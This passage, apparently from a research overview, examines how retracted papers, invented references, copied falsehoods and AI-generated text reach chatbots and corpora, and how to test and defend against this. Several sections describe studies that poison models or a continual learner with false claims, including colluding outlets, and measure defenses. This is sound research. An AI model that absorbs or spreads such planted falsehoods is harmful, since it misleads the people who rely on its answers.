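The last three are research tools, and they did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them use databases whose operators don't regularly update the retraction data. The marking was strict, since an answer that called an article "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. But the overview column may overstate how well some tools did, because a tool that failed to find the article got the same mark as one that left it out on purpose.

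*AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell articles. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted article in 74 cases, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the article behind a question. Better search can therefore bring more retracted work into the answers. DeepSeek's low number isn't necessarily a sign of caution.

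Companies have since replaced many of these versions, so the error rates probably don't describe current products. The newest example is only an anecdote. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), McIntosh and Agrawal reported asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It named one paper as "the most directly relevant" and did not mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017.

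### Checking status twice

Adding retraction data to an index seems to make a research tool cite far fewer retracted papers. In June 2025, journalists tested four tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging (MIT Technology Review, *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers*, 2025). Consensus referred to 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17, Perplexity to 11 and Elicit to five, all without warning that they had been retracted. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. When the journalists repeated the test in August, Consensus cited five of the papers. The retraction data is the obvious explanation for the drop, though other parts of the product may also have changed over the summer.

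(The 21 papers came from an earlier test of GPT-4o. According to MIT Technology Review, its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases. Labenbacher and colleagues, citing what appears to be the same study, put unacknowledged references to retracted work at more than 70% of prompts. Anyone who needs the figure should take it from the original paper.)

A retraction check made at indexing time goes out of date. If a journal retracts a paper the day after an update, the paper will still be listed as valid until the next update. The system should therefore check the status again after retrieval, which takes little work because only a few passages are left by then. The librarian Aaron Tay told MIT Technology Review that most academic search engines don't do this.

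An ordinary program should do the lookup every time, because a vague warning in the prompt may not be enough. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a small artificial task of reporting the code assigned to an item, or abstaining. When a record in a tool result (text that a program returns to the model) contained a wrong code, the model repeated it in 14 of 24 trials. When metadata marked the record "unchecked", it did so in 15 of 24. The metadata also seemed to make the model less likely to use correct records, since it gave the right code in three of 12 trials with the metadata and 11 of 12 without it.

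In a separate run, the model could use a tool to look up the correct code. It did so in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time. The runs differed in other ways, and the 14 wrong answers fell to seven when Bronder repeated that part four days later, so the exact numbers aren't reliable. But the contrast makes sense, because the label "unchecked" gives a model a reason for doubt without a better answer. The labels in Gracia's test of EU law worked far better, probably because the correct wording came with them. A status label should include the corrected text if there is one.

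How a system should handle a retracted paper depends on the question. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend that research tools exclude such papers by default or flag them clearly. For general chatbots they favour flagging, because someone may want to know a retracted paper's history. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) proposes a score for AI research systems that similarly distinguishes using retracted work without a warning from discussing it neutrally. A system could drop Wakefield's paper when a parent asks about vaccine safety, but keep it, with the retraction notice, when a student asks why the *Lancet* retracted it.

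### Retrieving more than one side

Status checks don't find contrary evidence that the search missed. Chauhan points out that a query built around a hypothesis often resembles the abstracts that support it more closely than it resembles reports of failed effects, which may use different words. A second search for failed replications, corrections and criticism of the claim could find some of the missed evidence.

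The system should also fetch more passages than it needs. If eight of the top ten results are copies of one agency report, removing the duplicates leaves only three sources. If the system fetches 50 results, groups copies of the same source, and takes the best passage from each of the first ten groups, a lesser-known page that disproves the report is more likely to reach the model.

### How models weigh sources

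The remaining sources may still disagree, and models already favour some kinds of source over others. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model saw two tables about an invented person, building or product. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. Because everything was invented, the model couldn't rely on memory. The researchers then named a source for each table and measured the difference:

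source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources named)

Suppose answer A has a probability of 50% before any sources are named. If naming a government agency as the source of A and a social media user as the source of answer B raises that probability to 60%, the preference for the agency is 10 percentage points.

Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still usually chose one of the conflicting answers, even though nothing in the prompt showed which was right.

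This ranking is a sensible default, but it can also make an error look credible. A newspaper published the false story about Dave Gorman's hitchhike, and he denied it on Twitter. A system that ranked sources by type would place the newspaper story above his denial.

Repetition could reverse the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

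- Two identical tables from the same user moved the models' answers towards the user's version by 30.0 points on average.
- Two identical tables from different users moved them by 33.9 points.
- A single table with both users' names in the heading moved them by only 6.2 points.

All the models favoured the social media claim when it appeared in two tables, even if both came from the same user, but they stayed with the government's version when the claim appeared in only one. Repeating the text therefore had much more effect than adding a second source. A system can reduce this repetition bias by giving each claim once and listing its sources beside it. But this format may also understate real agreement, because adding a second user's name had little effect even though it created a majority.

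Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition. This reduced the bias, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. They trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, the "student", to give the same answers with repeated tables as the original model, the "teacher", gave without repetition. Training minimised

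L = 0.2 × D(teacher, single ‖ student, single) + 0.8 × D(teacher, single ‖ student, repeated)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term preserves the model's existing source preferences, and the second penalises any change caused by repetition.

Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this method cut the effect of repeating an unattributed claim against a government source from 45.9 points to 9.55, a 79.2% reduction. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the competing claim came from social media, the reduction was 78.3%. The method worked on types of source absent from the training data, but the researchers tried it on only one small model, with neat tables and two possible answers. News articles repeat one another less exactly, and each also contains other claims.

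### Telling a model that reports share a source

Metales and colleagues instead tested whether a model would accept a claim as true. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, each made in one or more short reports from invented outlets. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted.

| Evidence in the prompt | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
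|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three copies, with a table showing their common origin | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

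The two small models treated copies as confirmation, and the note made no significant difference. But with ten copies, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4. Three copies from one outlet also had no effect on Llama, although the same model followed repeated text from a single user in Schuster and colleagues' test. Perhaps repetition influences a model more when it must choose between two answers than when it judges whether a single claim is true.

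Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0% is misleading because, with the note, the model also rejected every true claim about invented people. Three copies from one source provide about as much evidence as one report, and the model accepted 64% of claims with one unlabelled report. It therefore treated the note as a warning against the claim instead of a correction to the number of independent reports. When it could also answer "Unsure", it gave that answer for every claim with the note, which is much more reasonable. A system that supplies provenance notes should always allow that answer.

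A wrong note could also do harm. When the researchers labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. If the reports had been independent, the note would have led the model to discount good evidence. The opposite mistake, labelling copies as independent, did not significantly raise acceptance in any model.

### One report per chain

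If a model ignores notes about copying, the system can remove the copies before they reach the model. Metales and colleagues tested this with a "continual learner", a small model that keeps training on incoming news. A second model, the judge, decides which claims the learner may train on. In a simulated news stream, showing the judge only the earliest report from each detected chain of copies cut its acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the judge. Acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 points.

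Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited least because it usually accepted the first report anyway. Repetition mattered mainly because it helped claims pass the judge. In runs without a judge, the learner learned 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every copy, and 83% when it trained on each claim once.

The researchers then inserted the claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran their detectors for wording and for new names on them. Only the two small models acted as judges this time. They read the outlet's name and the inserted sentence, and accepted these shares of the claims:

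| Judge and evidence | True claims | Copied lies | Reworded lies | Reworded lies with invented details | Lies from colluding outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4, all reports | 51% | 57% | 67% | 67% | 62% |
| phi4, one report per chain | 49% | 9% | 14% | 34% | 61% |
| Llama 3.2, all reports | 34% | 56% | 62% | 62% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2, one report per chain | 24% | 7% | 9% | 25% | 30% |

The result for copied lies is partly circular, because the researchers found those chains with the same wording detector. The reworded lies are a fairer test, and the gain on them is slightly larger, at least when the rewriter adds no invented details. With phi4 as judge, the learner absorbed 26% of the reworded lies about invented people, down from 93%.

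With phi4 as the judge, acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 points. With Llama 3.2 it fell by 10, because repetition had also made that model more likely to accept true claims.

The method does not protect against colluding outlets, and it made Llama's results slightly worse. Llama still accepted the same lies but fewer true claims, so lies rose from 23% to 30% of the claims it accepted.

A better judge would help even against collusion. A simulated judge that was right 90% of the time accepted 90% of the truths and only 12% of the lies under every kind of attack. But that accuracy was assumed, and it would be hard to achieve for claims about unknown people. None of the real models could tell true claims about the invented people from false ones, so a real judge would need evidence from outside the reports, or permission to wait for more.

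### An answer that counts its sources

Suppose someone asks how many homes lost power in a storm, and the system retrieves nine passages (an invented example).

| Passages | Homes without power | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| An agency story and five reprints | 40,000 | The power company's first statement |
| A local newspaper's article, with its own interviews | 40,000 | The agency story |
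| The power company's correction | 14,000 | The company's meters |
| An emergency service's report | 13,500 | The service's own survey |

A model that counts passages would say 40,000, by seven to two. A better answer would be:

> About 14,000 homes lost power. The power company's corrected figure, from its meters, is 14,000, and an emergency service's survey found 13,500. These two sources appear to be independent. Seven news reports give a figure of 40,000, but they all rely on the company's first statement, which it corrected the next day.

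The answer mentions the wrong number because the reader may well see it elsewhere. It also treats the local newspaper as a copy for this figure, although its interviews are original, so the system has to trace where each article got this number.

A count of independent sources needs the qualifier "appear to be" because detectors miss most articles that journalists write from a shared source, so the count will usually be too high. If a system has no information about where nine articles got a figure, its answer should use "nine articles" rather than "nine sources".

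If neither the correction nor the survey were in the index, the system should say that the only figure available is 40,000, that it comes from the power company's first statement, and that seven reports repeat it without a separate count. The number would still be wrong, but the reader would know that it comes from only one early statement.

The answer should also state the limits of the evidence, such as that the opioid letter covered only patients in hospital. Chauhan cites research in which language models' summaries overgeneralised scientific claims in 26–73% of cases.

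### Checking the citations

A reader who clicks on a reference wants to know whether the source supports the answer. An operator fixing an error also needs to know whether the answer came from that source, because a model can answer from memory and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied this in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it short factual questions, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts affected the decision to add a citation. That decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal activity at the point where it produced the answer was not among the most important influences.

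On questions that required several documents, one small model cited exactly the right set only 0.1% of the time, though some of its other citations may have failed only because of their format. Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citation raised the rate to 2.4%. Larger models may cite more faithfully.

A separate program or model can compare each sentence of the answer with the passage cited for it and remove citations that don't support the sentence. This check doesn't show whether the claim came from the passage or from the model's training data. If a model learned in training the false claim that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster, deleting the cited page from the index may not change the answer, and the model may cite another page that mentions him.

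## Errors that AI systems put back into the literature

A chatbot's wrong answer misleads one person, but if that person copies it into a paper or onto a website, search systems can retrieve it and later models can train on it. This is much like citogenesis, with a language model in Wikipedia's place. The process is harder to document because Wikipedia keeps dated versions of its articles, while a chatbot's answers usually leave no public record.

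### Vegetative electron microscopy

Vegetative electron microscopes, unlike scanning electron microscopes, do not exist. According to Retraction Watch, a Russian chemist who looks for fraudulent papers as a hobby noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in 2022, in an article on removing ibuprofen from waste water. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who also looks for fraudulent papers as a hobby, searched for the phrase and found several more papers, mostly with authors from Iran. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) report in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* that there were 22 by April 2025.

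Magazinov suggested that the phrase came from a scan of a two-column article from 1959. The words "vegetative cell wall" in the left column are directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and software that reads straight across the page joins them. Snoswell and colleagues describe the same fault in two papers from the 1950s.

Readers commenting on Retraction Watch's article offered another explanation. The Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, so a small mistake in the Persian would produce the phrase in translation. Snoswell and colleagues think this probably explains why the phrase appears in two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. If so, the phrase is weaker evidence of copying, because different authors can make the same mistake independently.

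Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently continued with the phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error was still there in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which were fairly recent at the time.

The tests show that some models could reproduce the phrase, but not where they learned it. Snoswell and colleagues compared public information about the models' training data and inferred that Common Crawl was the most likely source. That is plausible, although GPT-3 was also more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and larger models tend to memorise more rare text.

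It is also uncertain whether a model put the phrase into any of the 22 papers. GPT-3 came out in 2020, too late for the 2017 and 2019 papers. The phrase became more common after that, as it would if authors were using language models, but people who write fraudulent papers also copy from one another. A snippet from one of the original papers is much more likely to make a model produce the phrase than an ordinary request for help with a methods section.

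Publishers were slow to treat the phrase as a mistake. Elsevier told Retraction Watch that its editor accepted the wording as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction, but until then it would have told anyone who asked that the term was legitimate.

### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text on the web reaches chatbots. She and her team invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They published a blog post about it in March 2024, then two preprints (papers posted without peer review) on 26 April and 6 May. *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*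 summarises the findings.

The preprints contained plenty of warnings that they were fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", and at least one paper contained an explicit statement that it was made up. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes its participants as "fifty made-up individuals" and credits funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. It also wrongly gives the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and reports a stronger effect in skin types Q and Z, although the scale runs from I to VI.

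But the abstract doesn't mention made-up people or Sideshow Bob. Apart from the skin types and a pun in the title, it looks like the summary of an ordinary trial, with fifty participants and a p-value. A system that indexes only abstracts, or splits papers into passages, could easily retrieve the result without the admission that the participants were made up.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms matched. Some of the questions named the condition, while others only described discoloured eyelids. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she had ruled those out and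 mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

These answers came within about six weeks of the first blog post. Osmanovic Thunström emphasises Common Crawl and training data, but also mentions that chatbots draw on the live internet. Developers usually stop collecting training text months before they release a model, so live search explains the speed at least as well. The cause matters for correcting the error, because taking down a preprint helps only when chatbots find it through search.

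The invented disease then entered a peer-reviewed journal. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (*Cureus*, 2024), Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. In one sentence, they describe bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cite a reference for it. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, which is plausible, but she reports no comparison of their answers before and after publication.

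*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publication. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives three irrelevant references in the paper as the reason, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and adds that the authors disagree with the decision. The preprint server marked the second preprint as *Withdrawn* on 10 April, a few days after *Nature*'s report.

Several chatbots gave corrected answers after the report came out. They can now find articles that expose this invented disease, so the corrections don't show that they would recognise another one.

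### References to papers that do not exist

Language models also invent references, often with plausible titles and sometimes with the names of real researchers. A sentence that cites one may be true, but it looks better supported than it is.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They searched for each title in large scholarly indexes and then in Google Scholar. Misprints and obscure sources always make some real references fail such a search, so the researchers subtracted the failure rate from before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which mostly hosts social science and law. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented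 references that year.

An audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet*, by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, found far fewer but also a steep rise. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. (Retraction Watch puts the total at 4,406 references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, give 4,046, as does a reader's comment below the Retraction Watch article, so the article has probably swapped two digits.)

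The two audits differ more in their rates than in their totals. Topaz's 4,046 references are about 0.004% of the 97 million his team checked, while Zhao's rate for PubMed Central is more than 60 times higher. Topaz's figure covers three years, including the early period when invented references were rare, but that can't account for most of the gap. His team checked only references with a working identifier, such as a DOI, which invented references often lack. Zhao's method includes those references but can't identify which ones are fake, and it would also count any other change that made references harder to match. The true number is probably between the two.

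Conference papers show a similar rise. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that the proceedings of a computing education conference contained 3 invented references in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

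Journals remove few invented references. When Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv preprints to publication, 85.3% of the invented references were still in the journal version. In Topaz's audit, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers.

An invented reference can then collect citations of its own. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes a non-existent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. When Google Scholar finds a reference but not the document, it may create an entry from the reference alone, and the entry gains a citation each time another paper repeats it. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, so people may have invented this reference without a chatbot, though Tay doesn't entirely trust the dates. When he asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, its proof that the paper existed was a web page that cited it.

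### Generated articles as sources

Journalists have also reported that chatbots cite Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by the AI model Grok. An answer that cites it isn't necessarily wrong, but an AI-written article belongs to the same copy chain as the pages it draws on. A retrieval system should therefore follow the article's references and count those as sources instead. If the article has no references for a claim, it shouldn't count as a source for that claim.

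In October 2026, Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, tested what happens when models keep writing from one another's articles. The experiment used 12 facts, each with a true and a false version, and four models. Two writers run by the same model produced short articles over five rounds. In every round, each writer received six items with the false version and two with the true one. From the third round, half the groups also received their own articles from the round before, while the other half received extra outside material of the same length. These are the results for the final round:

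| Articles, out of 96 | With outside material only | With their own articles returned |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Contained it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| Endorsed it | 22 | 14 |
| Adopted the true version | 25 | 22 |

When the models retrieved their own articles, they repeated the false claim slightly more often but endorsed it less, tending to present it as something other people believed. One article about a NASA briefing in Washington reported that "most community posts place the event in Houston". This wording added caution but still passed the wrong city to the next writer. In the muscle disease papers that Greenberg studied, by contrast, authors dropped the caution and kept the claim.

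The differences are small, and one model, Kimi, accounts for six of the seven additional articles with the false claim. AI models also scored the articles, and the main scorer, GLM, had written some of them, though a second model's scores changed in the same directions. The false version had a three-to-one majority in the starting material, so the experiment is better evidence of how an error survives than of how often one would become established.

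Liu also removed the false detail from some of the returned articles, for instance by replacing "in Houston" with "in one location". This made almost no difference. In one run, the false claim appeared unrejected in 35 of 48 new articles without the edit and 36 with it, because the outside items still contained it. A curator who cleans up model-written pages but not their sources should expect the same result.

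### What a curator can do

The simplest precaution is a date cut-off. The share of references that Zhao and colleagues couldn't match was stable until late 2022, so text from before then should contain few errors from chatbots. The curator should go by the date when a crawler saved the page, since the page's owner may have rewritten it after publishing it. But a cut-off at the end of 2022 would keep the "vegetative" papers of 2017 and 2019 and exclude every retraction notice and correction since. The date is better used to decide which documents need extra checks.

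One such check is whether a paper's references exist. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references, 33 of which were invented or had serious faults such as a wrong DOI. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. At that rate, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct in a collection where 0.39% of references are invented. The sample came from only three documents, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere, but a manual check in the computing education study similarly confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references.

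A curator shouldn't delete a paper because one of its references can't be matched. Most of the affected papers in Topaz's audit had only one or two invented references, but one had 18 out of 30 references invented, and a paper like that is worth excluding. The check should look for the cited document itself or a publisher's record, because a page that cites a document doesn't show that it exists. The bixonimania preprints would still have passed this check, since they existed and had DOIs.

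Anyone building a system that cites sources can prevent most invented references. In a method Tay describes, each retrieved passage has an identifier, and the model writes only that identifier when it cites the passage. An ordinary program checks that the identifier belongs to a retrieved document, then fills in the author, title and date. This keeps the model from inventing a paper, though it can still misdescribe the one it cites.

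Known nonsense phrases are easier to find. The Problematic Paper Screener searches 130 million articles every week for such phrases, including "vegetative electron microscopy". A corpus builder could use a similar watch list, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that deleting every match would also remove refutations such as their own article. A search for "bixonimania" would likewise find *Nature*'s report. It would also miss the *Cureus* retraction notice, which never names the disease, so the builder would still have to match retraction notices by DOI.

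The list works better for selecting pages to review. If a phrase has only a few dozen matches, a person can read each one, remove those that use the phrase as a real term and keep those that explain it. For common phrases, a model would need to make a first pass. A wrong date or dosage, however, contains no unusual words to search for.

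## Testing a corpus, a model or an index for copied errors

When someone has published a correction, a tester has both versions of the text and can check which one a corpus contains and which one a model gives. A full test could run like this:

1. Collect claims with a published error and a dated correction, such as corrigenda to EU laws.
2. Search the corpus for both wordings and count the copies of each.
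3. For each claim, write a question that the two versions answer differently, and have a second person check it against both texts.
4. Add control questions about similar passages that nobody has corrected, each with a plausible wrong answer.
5. Put all the questions to the model without documents, in more than one form, and allow "I don't know" as an answer.
6. If the system has a retrieval index, ask again with the index switched on and save the retrieved passages.
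7. Give the answers to a judge who doesn't know which version is the corrected one.
8. Compare the error rate with the rate on the control questions.

The passages saved in step 6 help locate a fault. If the search didn't return the correction, the index or the search needs fixing. If the correction was in the prompt and the model still gave the old version, the fault is in the model or the prompt.

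| Good result | What it can certify | What it can't certify |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds no erroneous wording | The corpus lacks that exact wording | That it has no reworded copies |
| The model answers correctly without documents | It favours the corrected version on these questions | That it will use the right fact in other tasks |
| The system answers correctly with its index | The index and model handle these questions today | That they will after the next update |
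| The model makes the right decision in a task that depends on the fact | The fact works in that task | That it works in others |
| A model retrained without certain documents stops giving the error | Those documents contributed to it | That they were the only cause |

### Counting copies in the corpus

Counting exact copies is fast even in a very large corpus. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) used a public index called infini-gram, which takes about thirty milliseconds to count how often a sentence appears in a model's training data. The count is a minimum, because a different quotation mark or line break hides a copy. Short phrases work best, so Nik Khah used sentences of 10 to 16 words. A 140-word paragraph typically returned a count of zero even when the corpus held many copies of the book it came from.

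A count of zero can also mean that the index was down or the query was malformed. Nik Khah began every batch with a phrase certain to be in the index, the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and rejected the batch if that phrase returned zero. For a corpus without a public index, *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes software that builds one on disk, which a machine with little memory can search.

### Gracia's 59 questions

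Gracia ran a large part of this test on the serious corrections to EU law. Claude wrote 59 questions and checked each against the original and corrected texts. Gracia put the questions to five models of 7 to 235 billion parameters, without supplying any documents. Claude classified the answers without knowing which version was the corrected one, and its second reading agreed with the first on 58 of 60 answers.

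Of the 295 answers, 167 (57%) gave neither version and one was a "don't know." The other 127 committed to a version, and 57 of those (45%) were wrong. Those errors are 19% of all 295 answers, so anyone who quotes the 45% should also mention that 57% of answers gave neither version.

Larger models did not do visibly better, and the kind of correction mattered more than model size. The models gave the erroneous version in 53% of committed answers about the scope of a rule, and in 32% of those about values, authorities, cross-references or meaning. For example, all five models answered that a certain test for plastic food packaging is optional, which matches the published text, but the corrected text makes the test mandatory.

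Getting only one "don't know" is weak evidence that models won't admit ignorance, because Gracia's short prompt pushed them to answer. A prompt that explicitly allows "I don't know" would probably produce fewer guesses, and the tester should count the "I don't know" replies separately.

### Why 127 answers are worth about 49

If the 127 answers were independent, the 95% interval around the 45% would run from 36% to 54%. But models tend to miss the same questions. All five gave the erroneous version on three questions and the corrected version on six, so these nine questions account for 45 of the 127 answers. Gracia allowed for this by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random and recalculating the share, which widened the interval to 31–60%.

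The interval grew from 18 points to 29. Since its width shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, the effective number is

127 / (29/18)² ≈ 49

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the same adjustment:

SE²(grouped) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of answers, s is 1 for an erroneous answer and 0 for a corrected one, and s̄ is the average of s. The sum covers every ordered pair of different answers to the same question. Matching pairs increase the sum and conflicting pairs reduce it. Gracia's nine unanimous questions alone widen the interval to about 32–58%. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that grouping tripled the standard error. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that handles such grouped data.

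Even the wider interval may be a little too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with up to 100 questions and found that the usual methods, including ones that allow for grouping, tend to understate the uncertainty. They recommend Bayesian methods for small grouped tests.

A sixth model would therefore add little to Gracia's test. Halving the interval would take roughly four times as many questions, or about 240.

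### The missing controls

More seriously, Gracia acknowledges that he included no control questions on passages that nobody had corrected. A model that picked one of the two versions at random would be wrong half the time, and 45% is close to that. The models may simply have learned few details of EU law.

If the models had also given a plausible wrong answer to 45% of the control questions, the published errors would have had no visible effect. If they had done so for only 15%, the published errors would be a likely reason for the difference. (Both figures are invented.) The controls should also be the same kinds of questions as the test questions, because Gracia's error rate was much higher for scope corrections than for others.

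### What the null result leaves open

Gracia tried to link the errors in the datasets to models' preferences by comparing a legal model with its general base model, as described earlier. The legal model showed no greater preference for the erroneous wording than the base model did. By a second score, averaged over the words or word pieces in each passage, it preferred the errors 4.1 points less often. The comparison included none of the five models that answered the questions. The study therefore shows that the errors are in public datasets and that models sometimes give them, but not that the models learned them from those datasets.

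The comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Nik Khah compared two model families on 747 sentences from six novels to test whether the family whose training data contained more copies of a sentence predicted it better. At ordinary numbers of copies, exposure explained less than 1% of the variation. The signal became strong only above about a thousand copies, but those sentences were famous lines, so the test could not separate the effect of fame from that of exposure. Most errors in EU directives presumably have far fewer than a thousand copies.

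The test would be worse if it dropped the base model and only checked whether a model gives the erroneous wording a higher probability than the corrected one. Nik Khah changed one word in each of 92 sentences, and the model gave the original a higher probability in over 90% of the pairs. The gap was about the same for sentences with one copy as for those with a hundred, so it reflected the author's choice of words rather than memorization. Gracia's design largely avoids this problem because both models score the same passages.

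### When the answer and the decision disagree

A model's answer to a direct question may not predict how it behaves when people use it to write briefings or make decisions. Tian and Rizoiu tested this in October 2026 with a game called Guess the Capital. They trained eight models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, using 1,000 statements for each target country, and trained matching versions on the true capitals.

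In the game, a board shows eight cities. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a rule picks the city that best fits the answers. It picks the right city even if one of the seven answers is wrong. The rule is fixed, so the pick can change only if the answers change.

After false training, the models favoured the false capital on 95.8–100% of direct questions. In the game, the false capital's share of picks rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with truthful training. These are four of the eight models:

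| Model | False capital favoured on direct questions | False capital picked in game, after true and false training | Right capital picked in game, after true and false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% and 21.3% | 56.5% and 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% and 2.8% | 95.8% and 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% and 13.4% | 88.1% and 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% and 2.7% | 99.4% and 96.1% |

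A tester who counts only the known false answer will miss some of the damage. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but only 10.3 of those points came from choosing the false capital. The rest came from choosing other cities. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best overall match can be Madrid.

The false statements affected decisions even about facts the model got right when asked directly. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which a right pick turned into the false capital. The same change happened in only about three games between two truthfully trained versions. A pass-or-fail score doesn't show that the model's preference for the truth in those 15 cases had shrunk almost to nothing.

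Further training on the truth restored correct direct answers, but not always correct decisions. In one experiment, where false statements had completely replaced the true ones, the corrected models won 10.8% of games, slightly worse than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements won 88.4% after the same extra training.

The corrected models' yes-or-no answers had become little better than chance, though they picked the false capital in only 25 of 825 games. They had won 81–94% of games before the correction, so the correction seems to have caused the decline, but only in models previously trained on false statements. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones in training, as they would in most corpora, the corrected models still won 82.7% of games and did not differ consistently from models without false training.

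These correction results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters and three runs. The exposure was also extreme, since false documents made up 21% to 35% of the text in the experiments with the two smallest models. The size of the effects is therefore weak evidence of how much an ordinary copied error would affect a model. But the experiments are good evidence that a correct answer to a direct question isn't enough to show that a model is free of a copied error.

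### Choosing questions that can find the error

Asking for an intermediate step adds little work to a test and can expose errors that a direct question misses. One of Tian and Rizoiu's models correctly gave the Chilean peso as the currency of Chile's capital. When prompted to name the capital first, it answered Berlin and the euro. Only four prompts met the researchers' strict conditions for this comparison. Across 231 questions, without applying those conditions, the models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first, and once when they didn't.

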